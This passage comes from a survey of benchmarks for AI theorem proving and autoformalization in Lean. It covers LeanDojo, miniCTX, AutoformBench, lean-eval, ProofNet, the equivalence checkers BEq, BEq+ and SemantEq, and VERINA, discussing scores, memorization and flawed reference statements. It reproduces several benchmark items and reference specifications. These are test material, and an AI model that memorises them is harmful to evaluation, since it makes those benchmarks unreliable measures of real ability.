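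Several systems have solved all 12 problems in Lean. One of them, described in Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four within days. Opus, working in Coq without special training in the language, came fairly close given how little attention Coq has received. Baudart and colleagues see this as evidence that general models depend less on a particular proof assistant than provers trained on Lean do.

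### What competition problems leave out

Neither suite contains a program, so a prover never has to reason about what code does when it runs, find a loop invariant or show that a function terminates. Nearly all the definitions come from standard libraries familiar to the provers, rather than from a particular project as in VeriSoftBench. The problems also come with little context. Aleph's longest proofs run to thousands of lines, but Aleph wrote those lines itself and did not have to navigate someone else's code.

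Some of the skill evidently still carries over between code and mathematics. Aleph moved from code to mathematics. Leanstral, trained mainly on mathematics, proved that insertion and deletion take logarithmic time in an implementation of AVL trees, a kind of self-balancing search tree. That proof took 2.7 million tokens.

Neither suite tests whether a model can write the statement to be proved, because both supply it. Mistral AI tested this skill when it used Leanstral to look for bugs in 57 code repositories. A tool translated the Rust code into Lean, and Leanstral inferred what the code was meant to do, stated this as formal properties and tried to prove them. When it couldn't prove a property, it tried to prove it false. This flagged 47 properties that the code violated, but only 11 of them pointed to real bugs. In most of the other cases, Leanstral had presumably stated a property that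 the developers never intended.

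## Proving theorems from Mathlib and building missing theory

Competition problems rarely need a definition that Mathlib lacks, but mathematicians who work in Lean spend much of their time defining new objects, proving dozens of small facts about each and using those facts in later files. Benchmark designers can test this kind of work by hiding proofs that a library already contains, or by choosing theorems that need theory the library doesn't yet have and leaving the model to develop it.

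### Turning a library into a benchmark

Hiding proofs takes less work, because people have already written them and Lean has checked them. Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023), in *LeanDojo*, extracted 98,734 theorems and their proofs from 3,384 Mathlib files. Training a prover also requires the proof states between tactics, which the source code doesn't contain, so LeanDojo records the state before and after every tactic. It also records each tactic's premises, the existing lemmas and definitions that the tactic uses. Lean could not give the premises' full names or locate their definitions, so Yang and colleagues modified it to do both. The proofs are short, averaging about two tactics per theorem.

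LeanDojo sets aside 2,000 theorems for testing and 2,000 for validation, which leaves 94,734 for training. During a test, the prover works through Lean one tactic at a time, and an unreliable connection between the two can distort the scores. An earlier tool wrongly rejected 21.1% of the human proofs, so a prover that reproduced them all would have scored about 79%. LeanDojo reduced these false rejections to 1.4%.

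### Random splits and unseen premises

Researchers had usually picked their test theorems at random. Two lemmas about quaternions, a kind of four-dimensional number, show why this flatters a model. In slightly modernized syntax, they read:

```lean
lemma conj_conj_mul : (a.conj * b).conj = b.conj * a := by
  rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]

lemma conj_mul_conj : (a * b.conj).conj = b * a.conj := by
  rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]
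```

`conj` takes the conjugate of a quaternion. The premise `conj_mul` is the rule that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates in reverse order, and `conj_conj` is the rule that conjugating twice changes nothing. Two lemmas that use these premises have identical proofs, so a model trained on one proof can copy it to prove the other lemma. Mathlib contains many blocks of such lemmas, and a random split often puts one lemma in the training set and its neighbour in the test set.

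LeanDojo also has a split called `novel_premises`, in which every test proof must use at least one premise that no training proof uses. The two quaternion lemmas use the same premises, so this split can't train a model on one and test it on the other. Scores were much lower on this split. Each system had one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem:

| System | Random split | Unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
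| `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic that tries fixed heuristics | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without premise lookup | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

ReProver, LeanDojo's own prover, is a small model that retrieves 100 possibly useful premises before each tactic. Its score fell by half on the premise split, but memorization cannot explain the whole drop, because the score of `tidy`, which learns nothing from training data, fell even more steeply. The theorems in that test set must therefore be harder, probably because the split leaves out every theorem whose proof needs no premises. The premise split is still the better test of a prover trained on Mathlib, but the gap between ReProver's two scores overstates how much it had memorized.

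These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The split has also become less useful, because it controls only the training that the researchers do themselves. A general model may already have been trained on all of Mathlib from GitHub, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training data may include many of the test proofs.

### New definitions and recent commits: miniCTX

A split by date avoids this problem for any model trained before the cut-off. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) contains 762 theorems, half for validation and half for testing. Some were added since March 2024 to Mathlib and to SciLean, a scientific computing library. Others came from recent projects, such as formalizations of the prime number theorem and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, or from a textbook and a physics library.

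A recent Mathlib theorem may sit in a file that appeared many times in the model's training data, but a theorem from a new project may depend on definitions that never appeared there. The model therefore needs the surrounding code, and miniCTX supplies everything above the theorem in its file, about 19,000 tokens on average.

With eight attempts per theorem, GPT-4o proved 11.7% of the test theorems from the statement alone and 27.1% when also given the preceding code. Hu and colleagues also trained two versions of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The one given only proof states proved 19.5%, and the one also given the file proved 35.9%. On miniF2F, where problems have no surrounding file, the two versions differed by less than one percentage point. One can therefore infer almost nothing from a miniF2F score about whether a prover can use new definitions.

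To find out which parts of a file help, Hu and colleagues removed them selectively from one file with many related lemmas:

| Context supplied | GPT-4o | Small model trained on files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| Imports, settings and definitions | 9.4% | 24.7% |
| The same, plus statements of earlier lemmas | 22.4% | 27.1% |
| The same, plus their proofs | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| The same, plus comments | 31.8% | 35.3% |

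Earlier proofs helped both models, as they seem to have done in the Verdi experiment in Coq. The effect of comments is too small to interpret. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 85 theorems, so adding comments changed each result by only two theorems.

On theorems chosen for their links to other files, adding lemmas retrieved from elsewhere raised GPT-4o's success rate from 34.9% to 39.5% but lowered the small model's from 44.2% to 16.3%. The small model had learned to continue a file, and a list of lemmas from other files looks quite different. It also proved only 19% of the theorems whose human proofs exceeded five lines.

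A date split also works only until models are trained on later data. Any current model could have been trained on the 2024 theorems, so only newer ones can rule out memorization. Hu and colleagues built a tool that automatically extracts theorems from new projects, and they planned regular updates.

### Tasks from pull requests: FLTEval

Mistral AI released FLTEval as open source in July 2026. The benchmark takes its tasks from pull requests (proposed code changes) to a project that formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. These tasks should therefore resemble a contributor's daily work more closely than isolated theorems do, but Mistral's announcement does not explain how a pull request becomes a task or state how many tasks there are.

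Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9% in one attempt and 43.2% in eight, up from 21.9% and 31.9% for its predecessor. Mistral AI compares the 43.2% with 39.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and puts Leanstral's cost at a seventh of Opus's, but doesn't specify how many attempts Opus had. If Opus had only one, it beat Leanstral's single-attempt score by 10.7 percentage points.

### Building the missing theory: AutoformBench

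In the suites covered so far, somebody has already proved each theorem in Lean, usually using lemmas that are still in the library. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 results that go beyond what Mathlib covers directly. They come from 24 sources, mostly MIT course notes, on subjects from probability to algebraic geometry. Experts with at least a PhD wrote each statement in Lean, along with the definitions needed to state it. A second expert and the researchers reviewed each formalization.

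The model receives this file and the textbook passage, including the proof in ordinary language. It can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib, but has no internet access. About a third of the tasks have more than one missing proof (one has 59), and a task counts as solved only if the model supplies them all. Each model had one run per task, with a limit of $200.

When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can process at once, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary and lets the model continue. The last column counts the tasks solved before that happened:

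| Model | Solved, of 341 | Share | Solved before the first summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% | 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% | 176 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% | 79 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% | 150 |

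DeepSeek matched Fable 5 by working much longer at a much lower price. On the 129 tasks that every model solved, it typically cost about a fifth of the median.

All nine models failed on 59 tasks. Astra was the only model to solve another 66, and it missed only one task that another model solved. Difficulty clearly varies by branch of mathematics. Every model solved at least 21 of the 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics, whereas even Astra solved only 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves. Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the branch than on the ability to build missing definitions and lemmas, but the results support a narrower claim, that the models mostly find the same tasks hard and do not specialize in different fields.

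Astra's accepted solutions suggest how much theory was missing. The median solution has 300 lines, counting only code that the final proof uses, and includes 20 auxiliary lemmas and 3 new definitions. Supporting material makes up 94% of the code, partly because authors normally split long proofs into lemmas. The new definitions, which appear in 73% of the solutions, are better evidence of missing theory. Fewer models solved the tasks for which Astra needed more code (rank correlation −0.84). This is consistent with missing theory, but it would also be true if long proofs were simply harder.

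Failed runs cost only about $57 on average, even though the harness rejects most early admissions of defeat and prompts the model to work harder. The limit was $200, so many failures were not due to lack of money. Persistence also seems to explain most of what Opus 5 gained from running in Claude Code, where it solved 218 tasks. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code, and in 18 of them it had pursued the same mathematical approach in the standard harness but stopped too soon.

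Two further experiments tested the effect of removing tools and the textbook. On the 230 tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with the full set of tools but only 6 when it had to answer in one go without running Lean. Removing the textbook made little difference. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with it and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 and 133. Gemini's 136 is well below its main score of 179, so the conditions must have differed somehow, but the comparison suggests that current models already know most of this mathematics and have difficulty expressing it in Lean.

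AutoformBench lets a model build on Mathlib, whereas LCS-Bench, introduced in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), comes from a stand-alone formalization of a logic textbook. That formalization covers 341 textbook items, 327 of which are in the benchmark.

### An open competition: lean-eval

The developers of Lean run lean-eval, a public benchmark of theorems that are easy to state with Mathlib's definitions but hard to prove. Most already have a published proof in ordinary language. One example, with shortened names, is the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions:

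```lean
theorem wang_zahl_kakeya_dimH {K : Set Space}
    (hK : IsKakeya K) : dimH K = 3 := by
  sorry
```

The Kakeya theorem says that any set in three-dimensional space containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction has dimension 3. The catalogue ranges from basic results such as the finite Ramsey theorem to recent research, including theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. Some tasks also require the model to construct an object. In one, it must define the Jacobian of a curve and then prove the properties that make the definition correct.

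Anyone can propose a problem. Under Lean's instructions, the proposer writes the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, adds a file with details such as the title and source, and opens a pull request. Automatic checks confirm that everything compiles, and reviewers decide whether to admit the problem. While preparing the first set, the organizer usually dropped problems that the prover Aristotle could solve with a single query. The organizer acknowledges that this puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

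Entrants run their own systems and submit only the finished code. A program called comparator checks whether it proves the original statement. The organizers hoped most problems would be out of reach at launch. The results repository dates from April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, and by mid-October Axiom Prover had already solved 264 of the 304 problems. On the latest Lean leaderboard, a team called Humanfia is just behind it with 262. Both have proved the Kakeya theorem. Axiom Prover has also constructed a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which settles a question that was open for decades.

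These standings compare teams rather than models, because entrants choose their own budgets, tools and number of attempts. The labels can also mislead. Humanfia appears as "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol", but it proved the Kakeya theorem with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For another theorem, about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces, its system imported ten existing projects from a shared library and adapted code from several of them. The rules allow this, so a problem gets easier as the available libraries grow. Many accepted solutions also become public after two months, so later entrants can study them.

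### The size of the tasks

AI systems have already completed Lean projects much larger than most of these tasks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* plots the number of theorems proved along the way on a scale that reaches 35,000.

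LCS-Bench comes from another large project, which formalized a logic textbook in 85,000 lines of Lean. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* describes the work as partly automated, with experts involved throughout.

| Work in Lean | Size |
|---|---|
| Human proofs in miniCTX | 8.5 lines on average |
| GPT-6 Astra's AutoformBench solutions | Median 300 lines, longest 2,640 |
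| Aleph Prover's longest PutnamBench proof | 7,598 lines |
| Logic textbook behind LCS-Bench | 85,000 lines |

Line counts are a crude measure of difficulty. For example, only 28,000 of the logic textbook's lines are proof. Still, the longest AutoformBench solution is far shorter than the textbook. The 59 tasks that no model solved are weak evidence of a limit on what AI can formalize, because the nine models were tested in a single run on a limited budget, whereas Claude worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days.

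### Whether anyone else could use the proof

Besides correctness, Mathlib's reviewers care whether a definition is general enough for other people's theorems and whether the code will be easy to maintain. A model that needs a fact about real matrices may define everything for real matrices alone, even if the same argument works over any field. Lean will accept the proof, but anyone who later needs the fact for complex matrices will have to prove it again.

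Lean's description of lean-eval states that the benchmark does not measure whether code is readable or reusable. Humanfia's proof about three-dimensional spaces shows how different proving a theorem can be from writing such code. It consists of 5,271 files, which the team joined mechanically into 1,083 modules so that the checker would finish in time. Arnal and colleagues also caution that an accepted AutoformBench solution may not be fit for Mathlib. FLTEval starts from real pull requests, but its published scores are pass rates and don't show whether a maintainer would merge the code.

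Machines can now produce proofs much faster than people can review them. Lean Pool's *lean-pool*, the shared library from which Humanfia imported its ten projects, accepts work outside Mathlib's scope and replaces human review with automatic style checks and review by language models. This keeps correct proofs available and compatible with the latest Mathlib, but the standard is lower than Mathlib's.

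Reuse would be easier to test than readability. AutoformBench gives every task a separate workspace, so a model may build the same missing theory twice for two theorems from one chapter. Arnal and colleagues propose testing whether models can recognize what related theorems have in common and build it once. Such a test could measure how much less work the second theorem takes when the model has its own code from the first.

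## Translating mathematical statements and testing whether they are equivalent: ProofNet

In the mathematical suites covered so far, the model starts from a formal statement. ProofNet also tests whether a model can write that statement itself, given a theorem in ordinary language. Such a translation is harder to score than a proof because Lean can confirm that a statement is well-formed, meaning that the syntax is right and every name exists and has the right type, but not that it means the same as the original.

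### The exercises and the four tasks

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *ProofNet*, collected 371 exercises, most of them from well-known undergraduate textbooks on analysis, linear algebra, abstract algebra and topology. Each comes with an informal statement, an informal proof and a formal statement in Lean 3, the predecessor of today's Lean 4. There are no formal proofs. This material supports four tasks:

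- proving the formal statement in Lean
- proving the informal statement in ordinary language
- translating the statement, in either direction
- translating the informal proof into Lean, with the formal statement given

An exercise usually applies a general result to one concrete case, whereas Mathlib's theorems are as general as possible. Azerbayev and colleagues wanted this difference. Language models train on Mathlib, so the team left out any statement that was already in the library or seemed likely to enter it. They also excluded exercises that ask for an unknown quantity, which avoids the problem, present in PutnamBench, of deciding what counts as an answer.

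The paper's first example shows how noisy such a collection can be. The exercise is to show that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides the order of the group) for some prime factor p of 312. The proof printed with it is for a group of order 351, and it wrongly factors 351 as 3² · 13, which is 117. The same method works for 312. The number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, so there is only one, and a unique Sylow p-subgroup is normal.

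The formal statement has a flaw too. In current syntax and with a new name, it reads:

```lean
theorem normal_sylow {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    (hG : Fintype.card G = 312) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), (P : Subgroup G).Normal := by
  sorry
```

This statement does not require `p` to be prime or to divide 312. A prover can choose 5, for which the Sylow subgroup contains only the identity and is therefore normal in any group. The theorem is true, but proving it does not solve the exercise, much as verifying a program against a weak specification may not show that the program does what was intended.

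### Well-formed and correct translations in 2023

Azerbayev and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, twelve sample translations and then the exercises. Codex produced well-formed Lean for 23.7% of the 186 test statements (about 44), and a person who knew Lean judged its translations correct for 13.4% (about 25).

A second experiment shows the difference between the two measures more clearly. The team took Codex's first attempt, looked up the Mathlib statements most similar to it and added them to the prompt. The share of well-formed translations nearly doubled, to 45.2%, but the share of correct ones rose only to 16.1%. That is 40 more translations that Lean accepted and 5 more that were correct. The examples evidently helped Codex use Mathlib's vocabulary, which is only part of translating a statement correctly.

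Much of the rest is information the exercise leaves out. One exercise from a linear algebra textbook is to prove that a subspace U of V satisfies U<sup>⊥</sup> = {0} if and only if U = V. The symbol ⊥ makes sense only if V has an inner product, and therefore real or complex scalars. A student knows this from the chapter, but a formal statement has to include it, and Codex left it out.

Codex did far better in the other direction, correctly translating 62.3% of the formal Lean statements into English.

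Later models show the same gap. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had several models attempt each statement 50 times and selected one attempt. For Llemma 34B, an open model trained on mathematics, the selected statements were well-formed for 84.2% of the test exercises and correct for 28.3%. GPT-4o had fewer well-formed statements (70.1%) but more correct ones (45.1%), so ranking the two models by well-formed output would have put them in the wrong order.

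### Proving each statement from the other

Human judges are slow and need to know both Lean and the mathematics. Comparing the text of a translation with a reference is quick but unreliable. The Mathlib examples raised Codex's accuracy but lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, from 25.1 to 14.8.

A language model can judge whether two statements match, but its verdict comes without a proof. In *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (Gießing, Satpute and colleagues, 2026), a model compared textbook statements with Mathlib theorems. Of 108 new matches that it classed as exact, 103 were right. But when tested against links that Mathlib's authors had already made, its "equivalent" verdicts agreed with those links only 64% of the time. Judging a translation often calls for an "equivalent" verdict rather than an "exact"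 one, because one theorem has many correct formalizations.

Another approach uses Lean itself. If a trusted formal reference exists, a program can try to prove the model's statement from the reference and the reference from the model's statement. If both proofs succeed, the statements are equivalent. Here is an example from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, slightly rewritten. The theorem is that a group of even order has an element other than the identity that is its own inverse. One version writes "even" with Mathlib's `Even`, and the other says that the remainder on division by 2 is 0. To prove the second from the first, the program assumes the first with `sorry`:

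```lean
theorem order_even {K : Type*} [Group K] [Fintype K]
    (h : Even (Fintype.card K)) :
    ∃ x : K, x ≠ 1 ∧ x⁻¹ = x := by
  sorry

theorem order_mod {K : Type*} [Group K] [Fintype K]
    (h : Fintype.card K % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ x : K, x ≠ 1 ∧ x⁻¹ = x := by
  have h' : Even (Fintype.card K) := Nat.even_iff.mpr h
  exact order_even h'
```

The conclusions are identical, so the only work is to turn the hypothesis of `order_mod` into the one that `order_even` needs. `Nat.even_iff` is Mathlib's theorem that a number is even exactly when its remainder is 0, and `.mpr` uses it from right to left. For the other direction, the two theorems swap places. `order_mod` gets the `sorry`, and the proof of `order_even` is one line that uses the same fact from left to right:

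```lean
  exact order_mod (Nat.even_iff.mp h)
```

Neither proof contains any group theory. Each just rephrases one statement as the other, which is good evidence that they make the same claim.

### BEq and BEq+

Liu and colleagues automated this test under the name BEq. Lean's built-in notion of equality by definition is too strict for this purpose. It treats `n + 0` and `n` as equal, for example, but not `0 + n` and `n`. BEq therefore has a language model with 20 billion parameters write the two proofs, and limits it to eleven tactics so that it can make only fairly simple conversions.

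An equivalence test's precision is the share of the pairs it accepts that really are equivalent, and its recall is the share of equivalent pairs that it accepts. On 200 expert-labelled pairs, BEq had 100% precision and 90.5% accuracy, so all 19 of its errors were equivalent pairs that it failed to prove equivalent.

BEq+, by Poiroux and colleagues, replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that runs on an ordinary processor. For each direction it tries three strategies in turn:

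1. It lets Lean's search tactic `exact?` look for a direct proof, and counts the result only if the proof uses the other statement.
2. It matches the conclusions of the two statements and then tries to derive the hypotheses of the assumed one from those of the other.
3. It proves the conclusion of the assumed statement as an intermediate fact and tries to finish from there.

On the pair about even groups, the second strategy leaves only the step from one form of "even" to the other.

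To measure BEq+, Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif from their own manual checks of model translations. Each of its 3,752 entries has an exercise, a reference translation, a model's translation and a label for whether the model's translation is faithful to the exercise. Of these, 1,142 are labeled faithful. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, so it accepted about 550 of the faithful translations and about 11 unfaithful ones. Recall was 62.5% for short references but only 29.6% for those over 165 characters, which have more parts that the two proofs must match.

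A rejection therefore means very little for a single translation. BEq+ is more useful for comparing whole systems. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores had a 0.974 correlation with human scores, compared with 0.655 for the share of well-formed statements. But its scores are much too low in absolute terms. GPT-4o scored 45.1% with human judges and only 23.4% under BEq+.

The shortfall also depends on the translations tested. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) applied BEq to another model's ProofNet translations and found a recall of 16.33%, again with perfect precision. The paper's alternative metric compares the structure of the two statements as trees, which gives a similarity score but no proof of equivalence.

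### Any two true theorems imply each other

Missed equivalences become rarer as provers improve, but a stronger prover creates a worse problem, because it can make a mistranslation pass as equivalent. Suppose a model translating the theorem about groups of even order writes "divisible by 4" instead of "even". The result is true but covers fewer groups. It follows easily from the reference, since a multiple of 4 is even. The other direction should fail, because a theorem about groups of order 4, 8 and 12 does not help with a group of order 6. But a good prover can prove the reference without using the mistranslation. Mathlib contains Cauchy's theorem, which implies that every group of even order has an element of order 2, and such an element is its own inverse.

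Logically, any two provable statements are equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", which imply each other because Mathlib contains proofs of both. An equivalence check that used a perfect prover would therefore accept any true statement as a translation of a true theorem, even if the two were about different things.

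BEq and BEq+ avoid most, but not all, such errors by keeping the prover weak. In one ProofNetVerif example, the reference statement is that if an integer a divides an integer b among the Gaussian integers (the complex numbers with integer real and imaginary parts), then a divides b among the ordinary integers. The model's translation is that if a divides b, then a divides b. BEq+ accepted the pair because Lean's simplifier could prove each statement while hardly using the other.

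SemantEq restricts the proof rather than the prover. Two statements count as equivalent only if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other. Li and colleagues allow four kinds of step:

- **Logical rearrangement**, such as changing the order of two hypotheses.
- **Rewriting** with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library. `Nat.even_iff` is one.
- **Change of variables**, such as going from all natural numbers to all non-negative integers.
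- **Weakening**, such as dropping part of a conclusion. This works in one direction only, so the way back needs a chain of its own.

The proof that gets around the "divisible by 4" mistake breaks the rules because it uses Cauchy's theorem, which is not an equation or an "if and only if".

Li and colleagues wrote two programs based on this definition. The first searches for a chain without using a language model. It then inspects the proof that Lean's kernel checks, because a tactic script can name the other statement even if the resulting proof doesn't use it. The program also repeats each successful step with the other statement removed, and rejects the proof if the step still works.

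| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert-labelled pairs | BEq | 100% | 73% |
| ProofNetVerif, all entries | BEq+ | 98.0% | 48.3% |
| ProofNetVerif test pairs, original labels | BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| ProofNetVerif test pairs, original labels | SemantEq search | 100% | 51.4% |
| ProofNetVerif test pairs, revised labels | BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| ProofNetVerif test pairs, revised labels | SemantEq search | 100% | 65.6% |

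The search wrongly accepted none of the 1,303 test pairs, though Li and colleagues know of one false acceptance in the validation half. It leads in recall by only 12 pairs under the original labels and 14 under the revised ones. Giving it almost nine times as much computing time added at most three pairs, because many of the remaining pairs need a step the search cannot take, such as constructing a new object.

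When revising the labels, Li and colleagues changed 102 from equivalent to non-equivalent but did not review the pairs originally labelled non-equivalent. The search accepted the same 242 pairs under both sets of labels, so its recall rose by 14 points only because fewer pairs were labelled equivalent. Of the 102 pairs, 88 came up for review because SemantEq's own programs had failed to certify them in both directions. A person made every final decision, but choosing pairs this way favours SemantEq.

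The same problem affects the results of the second program, which audits proofs written by a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote proofs for 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. When the prompt asked only for a proof that compiles, it proved both directions for 43 of the non-equivalent pairs, so an unrestricted test would do badly with a strong prover. The audit rejected all 43. With the best of four prompts, it certified 330 of the equivalent pairs (81.1%), compared with 266 for the search. The 81.1% is an advance on earlier methods. The perfect record on non-equivalent pairs is weaker evidence, since most of those pairs were classified as non-equivalent partly because the audit had rejected them.

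### When the reference is wrong or too general

All these tests compare a translation with a reference, so a mistake in the reference can make the result wrong. If the reference for the group of order 312 omits the condition that p is prime, a model that includes the condition will fail, and one that also omits it will pass. This affects ProofNet scores because the Lean 4 version of the benchmark kept the old errors. Poiroux and colleagues corrected 118 of the 371 entries and released the result as ProofNet#, which is the better version for automatic tests.

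In two of the relabelled pairs in ProofNetVerif, the translation falsely claims that a space of sequences is not locally compact. BEq+ had derived that claim from the reference. A true statement cannot imply a false one, so the reference must be false too.

A correct reference can also cause problems when it is more general than the exercise. One exercise in Rudin's analysis textbook asks for a proof that a lower bound of a nonempty set is at most an upper bound. ProofNet's reference states this for partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable. A model stated it for linear orders, which is closer to Rudin, whose ordered sets are linear. The model's translation is faithful to the book but not equivalent to the reference. ProofNetVerif originally labelled it "equivalent", and Li and colleagues changed the label. The new label is correct about equivalence to the reference, but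 the original is better for judging whether the model understood the exercise.

Reference specifications for programs are harder to obtain, so several suites that require a specification have to test it in other ways.

### Translation scores since 2023

The first row of this table is for Lean 3 and the others are for Lean 4.

| Published | System | Judged by people | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
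| 2023 | Codex | 13.4% | – |
| 2025 | RAutoformalizer, any of 8 attempts | – | 18.2% (BEq) |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, one attempt | 31.0% | 18.5% (BEq+) |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, one answer chosen from 50 | 45.1% | 23.4% (BEq+) |

RAutoformalizer, Liu and colleagues' own system, looks up relevant Mathlib definitions before translating. The gap between its 18.2% and GPT-4o's 31.0% may overstate the difference in accuracy, because BEq misses many correct translations. RAutoformalizer had eight attempts, any of which could count.

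To reach 45.1%, GPT-4o translates each exercise 50 times, Lean discards the translations that are not well-formed, and the program keeps the one most similar to the others. For a small open model, the chance that at least one translation passes BEq+ rose from 4% with one attempt to 41% with a thousand, but this gain is only useful if the correct translation can be picked out. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a translation is, and outside a benchmark there is no reference translation to compare against.

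Poiroux and colleagues' *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025), the published version of the same study, adds that translation gets much harder in research mathematics unless the model sees the surrounding code. On RLM25, a set of 619 statements from six Lean projects, GPT-4o scored 1.5% under BEq+ when given only the informal statement. It scored 20.6% when also given the preceding part of the file, and 24.6% when the proofs were removed from that part. In miniCTX, by contrast, earlier proofs helped GPT-4o prove theorems. Writing a statement requires the project's definitions and notation, and long proofs probably make these harder for the model to pick out.

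Other recent systems concentrate on finding the right definitions. Wang, Yu and Lou (2025), in *Improving Autoformalization Using Direct Dependency Retrieval*, train a model to name the library entries that a statement needs and then check that those entries exist. *DRIFT* (2025) breaks the informal statement into smaller queries before searching the library, and measures its translations with BEq+ at pass@1 and pass@10.

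GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so 45.1% is probably far below what the best models can do now. Li and colleagues describe models that formalize whole textbooks and research papers. They also cite an expert review of one such formalization, which found the agent weaker at choosing definitions than at completing proofs. Lean would not detect a badly chosen definition, since every proof built on it can still be valid.

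### Translating proofs

Faithfulness is also a concern in ProofNet's fourth task, translating a proof. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made small changes to informal proofs from miniF2F and MATH-500, another set of competition-style problems. Suppose a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and someone changes the 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, and Lean then rejects the step. The seven models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two systems built for translating proofs, often undid such changes.

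A translation that corrects an error in the informal proof helps someone who only wants a proof of the theorem, but it defeats the purpose for someone who wants to check the informal proof, because it hides the error. If ProofNet's scoring relies on Lean alone, it cannot distinguish a corrected proof from a faithful translation. A model given the exercise about order 312 and the printed proof about order 351 could write a correct proof for 312, and Lean would accept it even though it does not translate the printed proof.

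## Writing the specification, the program and the proof from a description

In VERINA, CLEVER, VeriEquivBench and VerifyThisBench, the model starts from a plain-language description of a program and writes the specification, the program and the proof. In VeriBench, it starts from a Python file instead. No checker can determine whether the specification is the intended one, so each suite needs another way to judge it. The suites use quite different methods, and the choice of method greatly affects the scores.

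### VERINA and the two ways a specification can be wrong

For *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) assembled 189 Lean tasks, translating 108 from two Dafny suites and adapting 81 from coursework in which students formalized problems from sites such as LeetCode. The coursework tasks were harder for every model. Each task has a description, a reference program, a reference specification and a set of tests. Testers can ask a model for any one piece and supply the others, or ask for everything.

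One task is to remove the element at position `k` from an array `s`. With new names, its reference specification is:

```lean
def removeAt_pre (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop :=
  k < s.size

def removeAt_post (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) (r : Array Int) : Prop :=
  r.size = s.size - 1 ∧
  (∀ i, i < k → r[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
  (∀ i, k ≤ i → i < r.size → r[i]! = s[i + 1]!)
```

The result `r` must be one element shorter than `s`. Elements before position `k` stay where they are, and later ones move one place to the left.

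A model's specification can look quite different from this and still be right. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits only correct programs, and complete if it admits all of them. Write P and Q for the reference precondition and postcondition, P′ and Q′ for the model's, x for an input and y for an output. The conditions, which must hold for every x and y, are:

| | Sound | Complete |
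|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | P′(x) ⇒ P(x) |
| Postcondition | P(x) and Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | P(x) and Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) |

The implications run in opposite directions for preconditions and postconditions. A looser precondition makes the specification harder to satisfy because the program must handle more inputs, so a sound precondition must allow every input the reference allows and may allow others. A looser postcondition makes the specification easier to satisfy, so a sound postcondition must be at least as strict as the reference.

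For example, the precondition `k < s.size - 1` is unsound because it excludes the last position and would accept a program that crashes there. The precondition `k < s.size + 1` is sound but incomplete because it also allows the position just past the end, where there is nothing to remove, and a correct program need not handle that case. A postcondition without the last line of `removeAt_post` is too weak, and therefore unsound. A postcondition that keeps all three lines but adds that `r` must not contain the removed number is incomplete, since removing the first 7 from [7, 7] correctly leaves a 7.

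### How tests stand in for a proof

VERINA's harness first has a language model try to prove each implication. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) observe in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that this rarely determines whether the implication holds, so most verdicts depend on tests. A typical task has five positive tests, each a valid input with its correct output, and twelve negative tests, where either the input violates the precondition or the output violates the postcondition.

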